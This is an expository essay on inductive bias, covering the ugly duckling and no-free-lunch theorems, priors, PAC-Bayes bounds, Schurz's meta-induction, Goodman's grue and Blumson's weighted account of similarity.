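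Suppose every binary target function on n inputs has equal weight, and we learn that input x has the label 1. Of the 2^(n−1) functions that give x this label, exactly half, 2^(n−2), also give the label 1 to another input, y. The label at x is therefore no evidence about the label at y, however alike x and y look. Giving y the same label as x is right half the time, no more often than giving it the opposite label.

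The no-free-lunch theorem also covers larger training sets, because the functions that fit them still split evenly at every unseen input, as in Mitchell's problem. The ugly duckling theorem gives this result only for a single example.

A tie between every pair of inputs does not rule out learning from larger groups, so we need this separate count when there are several examples. Suppose an even number of three envelopes contain money. Either all three are empty or two are full, which gives four arrangements, and suppose these are equally likely. Any two envelopes match in two of the four arrangements, so we learn nothing about either of the others by opening one. But once we have opened two, we know whether the third contains money.

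So a learner can generalise without treating some pairs of objects as more alike than others, and the ugly duckling theorem does not imply otherwise. In the envelope example, every pair is equally alike, yet two labels still determine the third. The learner relies on a strong inductive bias, the assumption that the number of full envelopes is even. This assumption concerns all three envelopes together, and no rule for carrying a label from one envelope to another would capture it. Giving all functions equal weight prevents generalisation because it excludes biases of this kind as well as similarity priors.

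### Counting only the listed features

An obvious reply to Watanabe is that nobody compares birds by asking whether they are "white or not large". If we count only sensible features, such as "large" and "white", 00 is nearer to 01 than to 11, as we would expect.

This breaks the tie, but the result depends on the list, as it did with the textbook's two descriptions of the same eight objects. If someone describes the birds by "large" and "exactly one of the two", 00 is as close to 11 as it is to 01.

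Which predicates look like compounds depends on which ones we start with. "Exactly one of the two" is a compound of "large" and "white" if we start with those, but if we start with the new list, "white" is the compound, since a bird is white if it satisfies exactly one of the predicates on that list. Goodman's "grue" is another example. Something is grue if it is green and we examine it before a certain date, or if it is blue and we do not. This makes "grue" look like a compound, but "green" looks like one to anyone who starts with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) groups the grue emerald and the ugly duckling together as examples of a relativity that comes from logic and language, and proves a general theorem that covers both.

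Restricting the list to ordinary attributes isn't enough either. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made this point in 1985 by comparing plums with lawnmowers. Both weigh less than 10,000 kg and less than 10,001 kg, both take up space, both can be dropped, and neither hears well. These attributes are less contrived than grue, but the list could go on forever, and so could a list of differences. Murphy and Medin conclude that any two things can be as similar or as different as we like, depending on what counts as a relevant attribute.

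In *Respects for Similarity* (1993), Medin, Goldstone and Gentner observe that a barber's pole would be more similar to a zebra than a horse is if being striped had enough weight. Suppose we list five attributes of a zebra (striped, alive, four-legged, hoofed and maned) and count how many the horse and the pole each share. The horse shares four and the pole shares one. If stripes count five times as much as any other attribute, the pole scores five and the horse four. Fixing the weights would determine which is more similar, but Medin and colleagues point out that the respects in which people compare things vary with the context and the task. Choosing the respects therefore introduces the bias that the list of attributes was supposed to make unnecessary.

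A list of features already assigns weights to predicates, one to each predicate on the list and zero to the rest. Blumson would instead weight each property by how natural or important it is. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) proposes giving more weight to predicates that a shorter program can generate. Either scheme can make some pairs of objects more similar than others, but each needs a reason for its weights that counting predicates cannot provide.

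Maclaurin and Sterelny argue in *What Is Biodiversity?* (2008) that classification by overall similarity is hopeless, because if every characteristic counts, a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee are all equally alike. David Stamos had already defended judgements of overall similarity as useful in *The Species Problem* (2003). Someone who meets a tiger in the jungle and doesn't treat it like other tigers will probably not survive, and human perception has presumably evolved to pick up the resemblances that matter to people. This is a good reason to trust some choices of features over others, at least for the kinds of things that mattered to our ancestors. But similarity still depends on the choice of features, since on this account natural selection has already favoured some of them.

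## Does every learner need a prior?

People often go straight from the no-free-lunch theorem to the conclusion that every learner has a prior, a weighting of the possible functions that was there before the data. The theorem does not get them that far on its own. The full argument has four premises:

1. The training data leave the label of every unseen input open.
2. A learner that makes predictions has to choose labels for such inputs anyway.
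3. Its choices amount to a weighting of the possible target functions.
4. The training data did not supply this weighting.

If all four are true, the weighting was built in.

Mitchell's count shows that the data do not determine the labels of unseen examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare results of this kind with the first half of Hume's argument, before he added that using experience to justify induction is circular.

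A program needs no bias if it answers "don't know" for every case outside its training data, or if it tosses a coin to decide each one. But neither program generalises, so neither can make predictions that are better than guesses.

The claim that choices amount to a weighting is weaker than it looks. It is true if the inputs always arrive in the same order. Suppose someone guesses each morning, by any method at all, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. We can build a prior over histories by assigning, after each possible past, probability 2/3 to the outcome this method predicts and 1/3 to the other, then multiplying these numbers along each possible history. A Bayesian with that prior makes exactly the same guesses.

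If the order of examples can vary, this construction can fail. Suppose a learner tastes one of two bowls, one hot and one cold, and predicts whether the other is tasty. After tasting the hot bowl, it predicts that the cold one is the same, but after tasting the cold bowl, it predicts that the hot one is the opposite. For a prior to make each of these guesses the more probable one, "both tasty" must outweigh "only the hot one tasty", which must outweigh "neither tasty", which must outweigh "only the cold one tasty", which must outweigh "both tasty". No set of weights can do that, because "both tasty" would have to outweigh itself. The learner has an inductive bias, since it always prefers one label to the other, but no prior explains its preferences.

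Wolpert does not need learners to have priors either. In his framework, a learner's expected performance is an inner product, which we calculate by multiplying its score on each target by the probability of that target and adding up the results. In the earlier example with three untasted bowls, suppose that half the probability is on all three being tasty and the other half is spread equally over the eight possible labellings. The best-fit learner then makes an average of 0.75 errors out of three, and the worst-fit learner 2.25. The best-fit learner does better because its guesses are aligned with the probabilities, whether or not it represents them internally.

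The current training data did not supply the weighting, but earlier data may have supplied most of it. They cannot have supplied all of it, as the count over past problems showed. The argument therefore establishes that a learner that generalises has some bias that did not come from its current training data, but not that this bias is a prior or that it is the same for every task.

### Indifference and the uniform average

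The averaged theorem gives every target function equal weight. One traditional reason is the *principle of indifference*, according to which we should give possibilities equal probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. But the resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

If oatmeal is either tasty or not each morning, three mornings have eight possible histories. If each history has probability 1/8, then after the first two mornings are tasty, the third is tasty with probability 1/2. But we could equally well divide the possibilities by the number of tasty mornings and give each number from 0 to 3 probability 1/4. Only one history has three tasty mornings, so it has probability 1/4. Three histories have exactly two, so if they share the probability equally, each gets 1/12. After the first two mornings are tasty, the third is now tasty with probability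 (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12), or 3/4. After ten tasty mornings, equal weights on histories still give 1/2 for the next morning, while equal weights on the number of tasty mornings give 11/12.

We were equally ignorant both times, so we cannot choose a division by appealing to ignorance. Equal weights on histories are not neutral either. Schurz (2020) notes in *Meta-Induction* that they make induction impossible. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald report, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap saw in 1950 that adopting them amounts to a rule "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future". Anyone who adopts them for infinite sequences of 0s and 1s is certain in advance that half of the entries will be 1s and that no computer program generates the sequence.

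Wolpert takes Schurz to favour equal weights on frequencies. He objects that statistical physics instead gives equal weight to individual arrangements of particles, and that thousands of experiments support this. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that he favours no particular prior, and that a prior in the philosopher's sense is a degree of belief held before experience, which experiments on physical systems cannot refute. In any case, the experiments give an empirical reason to weight arrangements equally in physics, so they cannot show that ignorance alone requires it.

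Wolpert treats the uniform sum over targets only as a tool for comparing learners, without appealing to indifference. He denies that the theorems describe the universe as uniformly random, and he calls it a category error to read them as based on assumptions about what anyone should believe. He adds that the learners tie even if we average over all priors instead of all targets, so denying that the world is uniform does not by itself favour any learner.

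Schurz answers that averaging equally over priors brings the uniform prior back one level up. This is true of Wolpert's average, which gives every target the same total weight. But Schurz's illustration doesn't fully support his claim. He supposes that an event has an unknown probability p, spreads belief evenly over all values of p between 0 and 1, and gets an expected probability of 1/2. If the same p applies to every morning's oatmeal, that is true only of the first morning. After two tasty mornings, a high p is more likely, and the probability that the third will be tasty is 3/4, as it was with equal weights on numbers. To rule out learning, we have to average over all possible priors on whole histories, including those in which each morning has its own unrelated probability.

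Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to where Wolpert places the burden of proof. In 1996 he held that users of an algorithm have no formal justification for it until they show that it suits the true distribution over learning situations. They ask why anyone should accept that such a distribution exists. If its probabilities are degrees of belief, assigning equal probability to every situation needs a defence, and philosophers and statisticians long ago stopped accepting the principle of indifference as one. If they are physical chances, someone has to explain what chance process generates learning situations.

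This objection seems to succeed against the claim that all algorithms are equally justified. It doesn't affect the count itself, or Wolpert's more modest point that logic alone cannot single out a learner. But a count of cases gives us no reason to *expect* a learner to do as badly as guessing unless we also believe that all the cases are equally likely.

### Supplying the bias as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald replace the averaged theorem with a weaker statement that does not weight the targets. They define a *data-only* algorithm as a fixed rule that takes a training set and returns a hypothesis. As in the worst-case theorem, every such algorithm performs badly in some situation where another performs well, so none is universal. Each has a built-in bias, and we can ask what justifies it.

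Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods are not data-only. Besides training data, empirical risk minimisation needs a class of hypotheses to pick from, Bayesian methods need a prior, and cross-validation needs a list of algorithms to compare. They call such methods *model-dependent*. A model-dependent algorithm is a function of both the data and a model, whereas a data-only algorithm is a function of the data alone. The model contains the bias, and the user can supply a different model for each task.

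On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether empirical risk minimisation works until someone names a hypothesis class. The papaya buyer might name rectangles in the plane of colour and softness. If she has reason to think that some rectangle separates tasty fruit from bad fairly well, the guarantee gives her reason to expect that, with enough papayas, the rectangle that makes the fewest mistakes on them will also do fairly well on new fruit. It gives her no reason to pick the rectangle that makes the most mistakes. Her justification is relative to her model, the class of rectangles, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald hold that nobody can reasonably ask more of a general-purpose method.

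The value of a Bayesian guarantee depends on whether the prior states its user's actual beliefs. If it does, no other method has a lower expected error according to those beliefs. Most practitioners, however, choose priors partly for convenience. In logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, a common prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero, and few people who use it believe that the true weights were drawn that way. These users can still rely on theorems that the method comes close to the best possible predictions if the model contains the true distribution. If the model contains only a useful approximation, Bayesian learning sometimes never settles on the best predictor available, however much data it gets. Empirical risk minimisation needs only the weaker assumption that some hypothesis in the class is useful.

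Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect their view with a criticism of Hume by the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha. Hume thought that all inductive inferences rest on a single principle, that nature is uniform. Sober objects that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but no woman is everyone's mother. Likewise, even if every program that generalises needs a bias, there may be no single measure of similarity that they all share.

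This explains why people can sensibly prefer cross-validation to its opposite without first proving something about the universe, but it does not justify the model. The papaya buyer trusts rectangles because of other fruit she has eaten, and that earlier inference had assumptions of its own, which turns Hume's circle into a regress. Okasha finds the regress less troubling than the circle because nobody has to defend one enormous assumption about the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this settles the matter. They expect the chain of assumptions to lead almost at once out of machine learning and into the ordinary problem of induction.

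One of their reviewers objected that empirical risk minimisation is biased whatever hypothesis class it is given, because it relies on the evidence so far not being misleading. They accept this and trace the bias to the assumption that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Under that assumption the bias is provably a good one, but the assumption also needs support.

Other algorithms do not separate cleanly into a method and a model. The nearest-neighbour classifier has a built-in distance measure, though cross-validation can choose how many neighbours it uses. In deep learning, the class of hypotheses contains nearly every continuous function, so it contributes hardly any of the bias. Billions of settings of the connection strengths can fit the training data perfectly, and the optimiser tends to reach particular ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that the bias here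 comes from an interaction between the optimiser and the network. Their defence therefore applies least directly to trained networks, whose users never state the bias they would have to justify.

### Testing a prior with PAC-Bayes bounds

Even if the data cannot supply a prior, they may be able to show whether a given prior suits the problem. *PAC-Bayes bounds* do this under one condition, that the examples are independent draws from a single distribution. (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct".) The simplest case concerns hypotheses that fit all n training examples. Let P(h) be the weight that a prior gave to hypothesis h before anyone saw the sample. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every hypothesis h that fits it has an error of at most

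(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The proof starts from the fact that a hypothesis with an error above ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than e^(−εn). If we set ε to the bound for h, e^(−εn) equals δ × P(h). The prior weights add up to at most 1, so the probability that at least one hypothesis fits the sample but has an error above its bound is at most δ.

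This proof holds for any target, but whether the bound is informative depends entirely on the target, because the bound is small only if the prior already favoured a function that turned out to fit. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and δ is 1 per cent. If a rule had a prior weight of one in a thousand and fits every example, the bound puts its error at no more than 1.2 per cent. Now suppose that there are 40 yes-or-no features and that the prior gives all functions equal weight. Each function's weight is then so small that the bound is about 760 million, which is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 1.

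The general version covers learners that end up with a weighting Q over many hypotheses and draw one at random for each prediction. The term ln(1/P(h)) becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which is the average under Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)). It measures how far the learner has moved from the prior. The other terms change slightly. This version is useful for neural networks because their connection strengths vary continuously and any exact setting has zero prior weight.

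The bound holds whether or not anyone believes the prior, provided the prior is fixed before the sample arrives. Otherwise we could wait for the data, put all the prior weight on a rule that memorises them and guesses elsewhere, and "prove" that its error is below half a per cent. A large bound is not evidence against the hypothesis, which may still be perfect. The bound covers only new inputs from the same source as the sample.

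Like the guarantees for empirical risk minimisation, these bounds are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because they limit only how likely a lucky fit is before anyone sees the data. So a small bound gives people reason to believe a rule only if they already gave it some chance of being true, though that chance can be tiny. The probability that coin flips match a given rule on 1,000 different inputs is about 1 in 10^301, so someone who had thought the rule one-in-a-billion likely would have almost no doubt left after seeing such a match.

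### Schurz's meta-induction

PAC-Bayes bounds still assume that the data come from a stable source. A proposal by Gerhard Schurz drops even this assumption. Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* describes it as a refinement of Hans Reichenbach's pragmatic justification, which held that induction is our best option even if we cannot show that it will succeed. The weak point in Reichenbach's argument was that something else might do better, such as a clairvoyant who really could see the future. Schurz applies induction to the prediction methods themselves. A *meta-inductivist* tracks how all the available methods perform and relies more on those with better records, so if the clairvoyant kept being right, the meta-inductivist would end up following her.

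The simplest way to do this is to copy whichever method has the best record so far. Wolpert uses a rule of this kind to explain the idea, but Schurz points out that it is not optimal in every world. Suppose method A is wrong in every odd round and right in every even one, method B is the reverse, and the copier follows A when their records are tied. The copier follows A in the first round and is wrong. B now leads, so the copier follows B in the second round and is wrong again. The records are then tied, so the copier goes back to A and the cycle repeats. The copier is wrong in every round, even though each method is right half the time.

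Predicting with a weighted average of the methods' predictions avoids this. Each prediction is a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is its distance from the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Each of the m methods starts with a weight of 1, and after every round we multiply its weight by e^(−η × its loss in that round), where η is a small positive number.

To see why this works, let L be the predictor's total loss after n rounds and L* the total loss of the best method. The best method's weight is then e^(−ηL*), so the sum of all the weights is at least that. A standard inequality due to Hoeffding shows that a round in which the predictor loses ℓ multiplies the sum by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). The sum started at m, so it ends at no more than m × e^(−ηL + η²n/8). Putting the two together gives

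L − L* ≤ (ln m)/η + ηn/8.

With the best choice of η, the predictor's average loss per round exceeds the best method's by at most √(ln m / 2n). This excess is called *regret*. For ten methods, it is at most 11 percentage points after 100 rounds and 1.1 points after 10,000. If the number of rounds is unknown in advance, a variant has a bound about two and a half times as large. The guarantee for empirical risk minimisation has the same expression, with hypotheses in place of methods. But the bound on regret holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one an opponent has designed to mislead the predictor.

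The result is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, although Wolpert agrees that it is a free lunch of a kind. The regret bound compares two predictors on the same sequence, and the theorem allows such head-to-head differences. Wolpert argues that these differences do not solve Hume's problem, because only expected loss matters in conventional Bayesian decision theory, and a head-to-head advantage is therefore no reason to choose a method. He adds that the guarantee is weak when applied to scientists, who consider only a few theories at a time and do not switch after every observation.

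He also disputes the claim that meta-induction will succeed if any method does. His argument uses one learner that always predicts the more common label in the training data and another that always predicts the less common one. He proves that under some prior, choosing between them by cross-validation does worse than guessing, while anti-cross-validation, which picks the learner with the worse score, does better. A shuffled pack of cards gives such a prior. Suppose eight of the first ten cards are red. If we hide each of the ten in turn, the "more common" learner is right eight times, so cross-validation chooses it and predicts red for the rest of the pack. But 24 of the remaining 42 cards are black, so cross-validation is wrong 57 per cent of the time and anti-cross-validation only 43 per cent.

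Schurz accepts the example but replies that the meta-inductivist in it cannot see the rival's predictions. The optimality result covers only methods that the meta-inductivist can observe. If he can see what anti-cross-validation predicts, he will notice over many shuffled packs that it does better and shift his weight to it.

Schurz says that averaging over all sequences with equal weights gives a probability of zero to the set of infinite sequences in which meta-induction does better in the long run than the methods it dominates. There are uncountably many of these sequences, and they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction can succeed, so he thinks we should not exclude them from the start. He admits that the short run is harder to defend, because the meta-inductivist incurs some regret. He considers this acceptable for a method that does well in regular environments and avoids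 large losses elsewhere.

Schurz seems right that the regret bound still holds despite the theorem, and there is some reason to use a method that is never worse in the long run and sometimes better, whatever its average performance. But his result has limited bearing on whether learners need a prior. Meta-induction is only as good as the methods available to it, so the list of methods plays the same role as Sterkenburg and Grünwald's model. The equal starting weights also work like a prior. If the best method starts with a share w of the total weight, ln(1/w) replaces ln m in the bound, just as ln(1/P(h)) appears in the PAC-Bayes bound. Both bounds are looser when the learner initially gives less weight to a method or hypothesis that turns out to be good.

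The guarantee also requires someone to reveal the outcome after every round. A learner that has seen the labels of six numbers and must then label the other 94 without feedback gets no benefit from it. Most of the learning problems discussed so far are of this kind.

### Whether the bias has to be a belief

A learner that generalises must favour some continuations of the data over others. It can do so without holding a belief about the world or judging that the new case resembles certain old ones. A practitioner who centres her prior on zero for convenience computes as if she believed that prior, although she does not. The creatures that Ebtekar and colleagues imagined, each born with a fixed function from situations to responses, need not believe anything.

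A learner can favour some continuations over others without using similarity. A program that labels every unseen bowl tasty, regardless of its data, favours one continuation without comparing any bowls. The learner with the three envelopes used its data, but not by comparing envelopes. The nearest-neighbour classifier compares cases because its designer programmed it to, but other programs may make the same predictions without computing any distances.

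"Prior" and "similarity judgement" often describe how a learner behaves, and we can check whether those descriptions fit. To check for a prior, we could train a program on one set of inputs and record its predictions on a second set, then retrain it from scratch on the second set and record its predictions on the first. If the preferences are circular, as they were with the two bowls of oatmeal, no single prior describes the program. Otherwise, we can treat the program as though it had a prior and use that prior to predict what it will do with new data, even if nobody finds the prior stored inside it.

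## Natural properties and weighted resemblance

A learner that generalises by similarity has to favour some predicates over others, and it can favour the wrong ones. Philosophers call a predicate *projectible* if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. "Green" seems projectible and "grue" does not, but philosophers still disagree about why.

### Grue emeralds

Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds, all before the date in Goodman's definition of "grue", and every one was green. All of them were therefore also grue. If each instance of a generalisation supports it, these emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Yet the first implies that an emerald examined only after the date will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, concludes that we must either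 give up the ordinary inference about green or find a relevant difference between the two predicates.

The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but so would the definition of "green" for someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" (grue with the two colours swapped). That speaker would define "green" as "grue and examined before that time, or bleen and not examined before it".

Banning only words that explicitly mention a time would not exclude "grue". Speaks notes that banning every word that could be defined by mentioning a time would exclude all words.

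A better attempt starts from the fact that people can see that a stone is green without looking at a calendar, but not that it is grue. This asymmetry is real, but it is a fact about human eyes. We would still need a reason to think that the predicates our eyes detect directly will continue to hold after the date.

### Which predicates are projectible

Goodman thought we justify rules of deduction by checking that they agree with the inferences we accept, and that we can justify rules of induction in the same way. His own answer therefore distinguished green from grue by how people have used the words. A predicate is *entrenched* to the extent that people have used it, or another predicate true of the same things, in past predictions. They have predicted that things will be green countless times and hardly ever that things will be grue. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but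 conflict, Goodman says to prefer the one whose predicates are better entrenched, because he thought entrenchment makes a category right and not the reverse.

The main objection to entrenchment is that it would equally justify a community that had always spoken of grue and bleen in expecting the next emerald to be blue. The emerald's colour does not depend on anyone's vocabulary, so it is unclear why past word use should help predict it. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022), the online edition of a 1965 article, accepts Goodman's criticisms of earlier solutions but argues that his own is also inadequate.

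Entrenchment also cannot explain how animals generalise, since they have no vocabulary. Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969) connected the grue puzzle with an innate human ability to recognise kinds. If we reward an animal for responding to a red circle, it will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes Quine's explanation that without some innate spacing of qualities, "all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different", and no animal could form a habit. This is Watanabe's result that all pairs of objects are equally similar, applied to animal learning.

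Quine applied the same idea to a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel. A black raven seems to support the claim that all ravens are black. That claim is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, ought to support it too. Quine answered that ravens and black things form kinds, while non-ravens and non-black things do not. So a predicate can be projectible even though its negation is not, which is impossible if every predicate counts equally.

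Quine thought natural selection explained why the innate spacing works. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he says that the sense of similarity, to the extent that it fits the regularities of nature, is "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection". He adds that people revise it as they grow up and that science eventually replaces it with standards drawn from theory. Biologists, for example, no longer group whales with fish.

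However, selection can only act on what has already happened. If one population of insects eats green leaves, another eats grue leaves, and the date in the definition of "grue" is tomorrow, then both have so far eaten the same leaves and left the same number of offspring, so selection has favoured neither. Quine could reply that the grue-eating population is unlikely ever to have existed, because an insect would need an internal calendar to track grue. That is plausible, but then the preference for green comes from which nervous systems are easy to grow rather than from selection. The same limit applies to Ebtekar and colleagues' imagined creatures, since surviving three days did not make them better than chance on the fourth.

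David Lewis instead located the difference in the world. His 1983 paper "New Work for a Theory of Universals" held that some properties are more *natural* than others, whatever anyone's interests are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* illustrates this with examples. Being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, and being a triangle is more natural than being a figure with three to five sides, none more than one and a half times as long as any other. Green is more natural than grue, and on this view it would be even if intelligent life had never existed.

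Lewis called the most natural properties perfectly natural and looked to physics to identify them, with mass and charge among the candidates. He ranked other properties by the length and complexity of their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones, which is a form of description length. If he is right, people who project grue are mistaken about the world, even if they habitually use the word.

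Appealing to natural properties does not obviously help someone who does not yet know which properties are natural. In the nineteenth century the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered that the word "jade" applies to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Being jade is therefore less natural than being turquoise. If naturalness determines how confident we should be in a generalisation, then people before Damour should have been more cautious about jade than about turquoise, although nothing they had observed gave them a reason to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the reply that the naturalness of the concept is what matters, and that the concepts of jade and turquoise are equally natural. That reply is incomplete without an account of what makes a concept natural.

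The ranking by definitions has its own problem, which Theodore Sider pointed out in 1995. Green and grue might both have only infinitely long definitions in terms of the perfectly natural properties, and they would then rank as equally natural.

### The argument that everything is equally similar

Goodman, Quine and Lewis agree that some predicates matter more than others, but they disagree about why. Blumson shows how much depends on their shared claim with a three-premise argument.

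1. Any two things that differ satisfy a fixed number of predicates in common, and each satisfies that same number of predicates that the other does not. This is the ugly duckling theorem.
2. Two things have one property in common for each predicate that they both satisfy, and they differ in one property for each predicate that only one of them satisfies.
3. How much two things resemble each other depends only on how many properties they share and how many each has that the other lacks.

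It follows that all pairs of distinct things are equally similar. The two things in any pair share one third of the properties that at least one of them has.

The conclusion is absurd, but no premise is obviously false. The second is true if a property is just the meaning of a predicate. The third seems to explain why two peas in a pod are so alike, since they are both green and round and differ in very little. Blumson considers the first premise, the theorem itself, secure at least for finitely many kinds of thing, so he has to reject the second or the third.

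### Why fewer properties do not help

Many philosophers reject the second premise because they hold that properties are *sparse*, meaning that only some predicates correspond to a property. For example, "white" might name a property, but "white or not large" does not name anything that could make two birds alike. Blumson replies that several well-motivated ways of choosing the properties still give every pair the same resemblance score.

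One option is to count only properties that something actually has, which excludes, for instance, travelling faster than light. In the example with four kinds of bird, suppose that large dark birds are possible but none exist. Nothing then satisfies "large but not white" or "large and not large", so crossing those two off the list of sixteen does not change the counts for existing birds. Any two of the three remaining kinds still share four properties, and each still has four that the other lacks, so the score is still 4/12, or 1/3.

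We could instead count only the most specific predicates, which describe a thing completely. For the birds these are "large and white", "large but not white", "white but not large" and "neither large nor white". Every bird satisfies exactly one of them, and birds of different kinds satisfy different ones, so every pair of different kinds scores 0.

David Armstrong's theory lies between these two. He denied that the negation of a property, or the disjunction of two, is itself a property, but he accepted the conjunction of two properties as a property whenever something has both. These rules seem to allow birds to share some properties and not others. However, Blumson uses an argument John Bacon published in 1986 to show that under them nothing can have more than one property.

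Suppose that "large" and "white" both name properties and that some swan has both. By the rule for conjunctions, "large and white" names a property too. But being large is equivalent to being either large or both large and white. If equivalent predicates count as the same predicate, as Armstrong agreed, "large" is a disjunction of two properties, which his rules forbid, unless "large" and "large and white" are the same predicate. The same reasoning applies to "white", so "large" and "white" would have to be one predicate. Each thing therefore has at most one property, and two things with different properties share none, so the score is again 0.

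Bacon seems to have thought that Armstrong had merely stated his rules carelessly. Blumson thinks the problem is more basic, because simpler selections also lead to constant scores. One could resist this conclusion by denying that equivalent predicates always stand for the same property, so that "large" is not a disjunction just because it is equivalent to one. But that requires a theory of when two properties are the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the most popular such theory, which gives properties a structure like that of sentences, leads to a contradiction when generalised in the obvious way. Consistent alternatives exist, but they are recent and need more complicated rules.

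### Weighting properties by their peculiarity

Blumson keeps every property and rejects the third premise. He proposes that some properties contribute more to resemblance than others, so we should add up the properties' weights instead of counting the properties. Weighting can do anything a sparse list can, since a sparse list is equivalent to giving each property a weight of 1 or 0.

He writes the weight of a predicate a as w(a) = 1 − p(a), where p(a) is its *peculiarity*. Peculiarity has three rules. It is never negative, it equals 1 for a predicate that is true of everything, and for any two predicates a and b that cannot both be true of the same thing,

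p(a or b) ≥ p(a) + p(b).

The last rule makes specific predicates count at least as much as general ones. "Red" is equivalent to "scarlet, or red but not scarlet", and these alternatives are mutually exclusive. "Red" therefore has at least as much peculiarity as "scarlet", and at most as much weight. By the same reasoning, a conjunction weighs at least as much as each of its parts, and a disjunction at most as much. Armstrong wanted something like this when he accepted conjunctive properties and rejected disjunctive ones, but Blumson gets it without rejecting any.

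If we replaced "≥" with "=", peculiarity would obey the rules of probability. Blumson considers this version first and finds it too rigid. If "red" and "green" both had a peculiarity of 0, "red or green" would too, even though things that are red or green are more varied than things that are red. Or suppose that "red" is as peculiar as "yellow" and "orange" is as peculiar as "purple". "Red or orange" would then have to be as peculiar as "yellow or purple", even though red and orange are more alike than yellow and purple.

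The rigid version also fails in a world that contains only two swans and two ducks. "Is one of the swans" and "is one of the ducks" exclude each other and together cover everything, so their peculiarities would have to add up to 1, and so would their weights. If the predicate that unites the swans had a weight of 0.9, the one that unites the ducks could have only 0.1, whereas "≥" allows both to have 0.9.

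The weaker rule also allows Quine's treatment of the ravens. Because "black" and "not black" together cover everything, their peculiarities add up to at most 1, but neither value determines the other. "Black" can therefore have a high weight while "not black" has almost none.

### Two swans and a duckling

To illustrate the rule with numbers that are not Blumson's, suppose there are just three things, the swans A and B and the duckling D. Seven predicates are true of at least one of them, and we can identify each predicate by the things it is true of.

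| True of | Peculiarity p | Weight 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| D only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A and D | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B and D | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A, B and D | 1 | 0 |

These numbers satisfy the rules. For instance, the peculiarity of the predicate true of all three is 1, which is more than the 0.8 we get by adding the peculiarities of "A and D" and "B only".

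The two swans share the predicates "A and B" and "A, B and D", which weigh 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. The predicates true of at least one swan weigh 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 3.3, so the swans resemble each other to degree 0.9/3.3, or about 0.27. Swan A and the duckling share predicates weighing only 0.2, and the predicates true of at least one of them also weigh 3.3, so their resemblance is 0.2/3.3, or about 0.06. Without weights, each pair would score 1/3, because it shares two of the six predicates true of at least one member.

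The swans come out more alike only because someone assigned a high weight to the predicate that unites them. If we swap the peculiarities of "A and B" and "A and D", the new numbers still satisfy the rules, but swan A now resembles the duckling to degree 0.27 and the other swan to degree 0.06. The rules give no basis for preferring the first assignment, because they treat the three animals alike.

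Blumson's rules also cannot distinguish green from grue. A green thing is either green and examined before a given date or green and not examined before it, while a grue thing is either green and examined before that date or blue and not examined before it. Each predicate is therefore a disjunction of two more specific predicates that exclude each other. If all these specific predicates have the same peculiarity, the rules set the same minimum for "green" and "grue", and whoever chooses the weights decides how far each exceeds it.

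Blumson could fairly reply that the rules of probability are useful even though they don't tell us the chance of rain. Once we have some probabilities, the rules tell us how they constrain others. But forecasters can get their probabilities from weather records, while the obvious source for the weights is our judgement about which things are alike. If we rely on that judgement, the weights cannot also explain why those things are alike. Even a complete table of similarities would also leave almost all the weights undetermined, because a hundred kinds of thing form only 4,950 pairs but have about 10^30 predicates to weight.

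### The problem of masses

Blumson leaves one difficulty unsolved. A 2-kilogram object is more like a 3-kilogram object than like a 10-kilogram one. For the account to imply this, some property that the first two share and the third lacks must have a positive weight. Suppose that property is weighing between 1 and 4 kilograms. Weighing between 1 and 3.5 kilograms is more specific, so it must have at least as much weight, and so must weighing between 1 and 3.6 kilograms, and so on for infinitely many other ranges. The first two objects share all these properties, so the total weight of the properties they share is infinite, and the proportion that was supposed to measure their resemblance is undefined.

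We could avoid this by giving positive weight only to properties that finitely many others entail. Blumson calls this unacceptably ad hoc, because it would exclude properties such as weighing between 1 and 4 kilograms, which does seem to make things alike.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar problem for a related proposal, which measures how unlike two things are by adding up the naturalness of every property that only one of them has. If we give every range of masses a positive naturalness score, any two objects with different masses are infinitely unlike. If we score only a few selected ranges, we have to favour some units over others, and similarity changes abruptly at the edges of those ranges.

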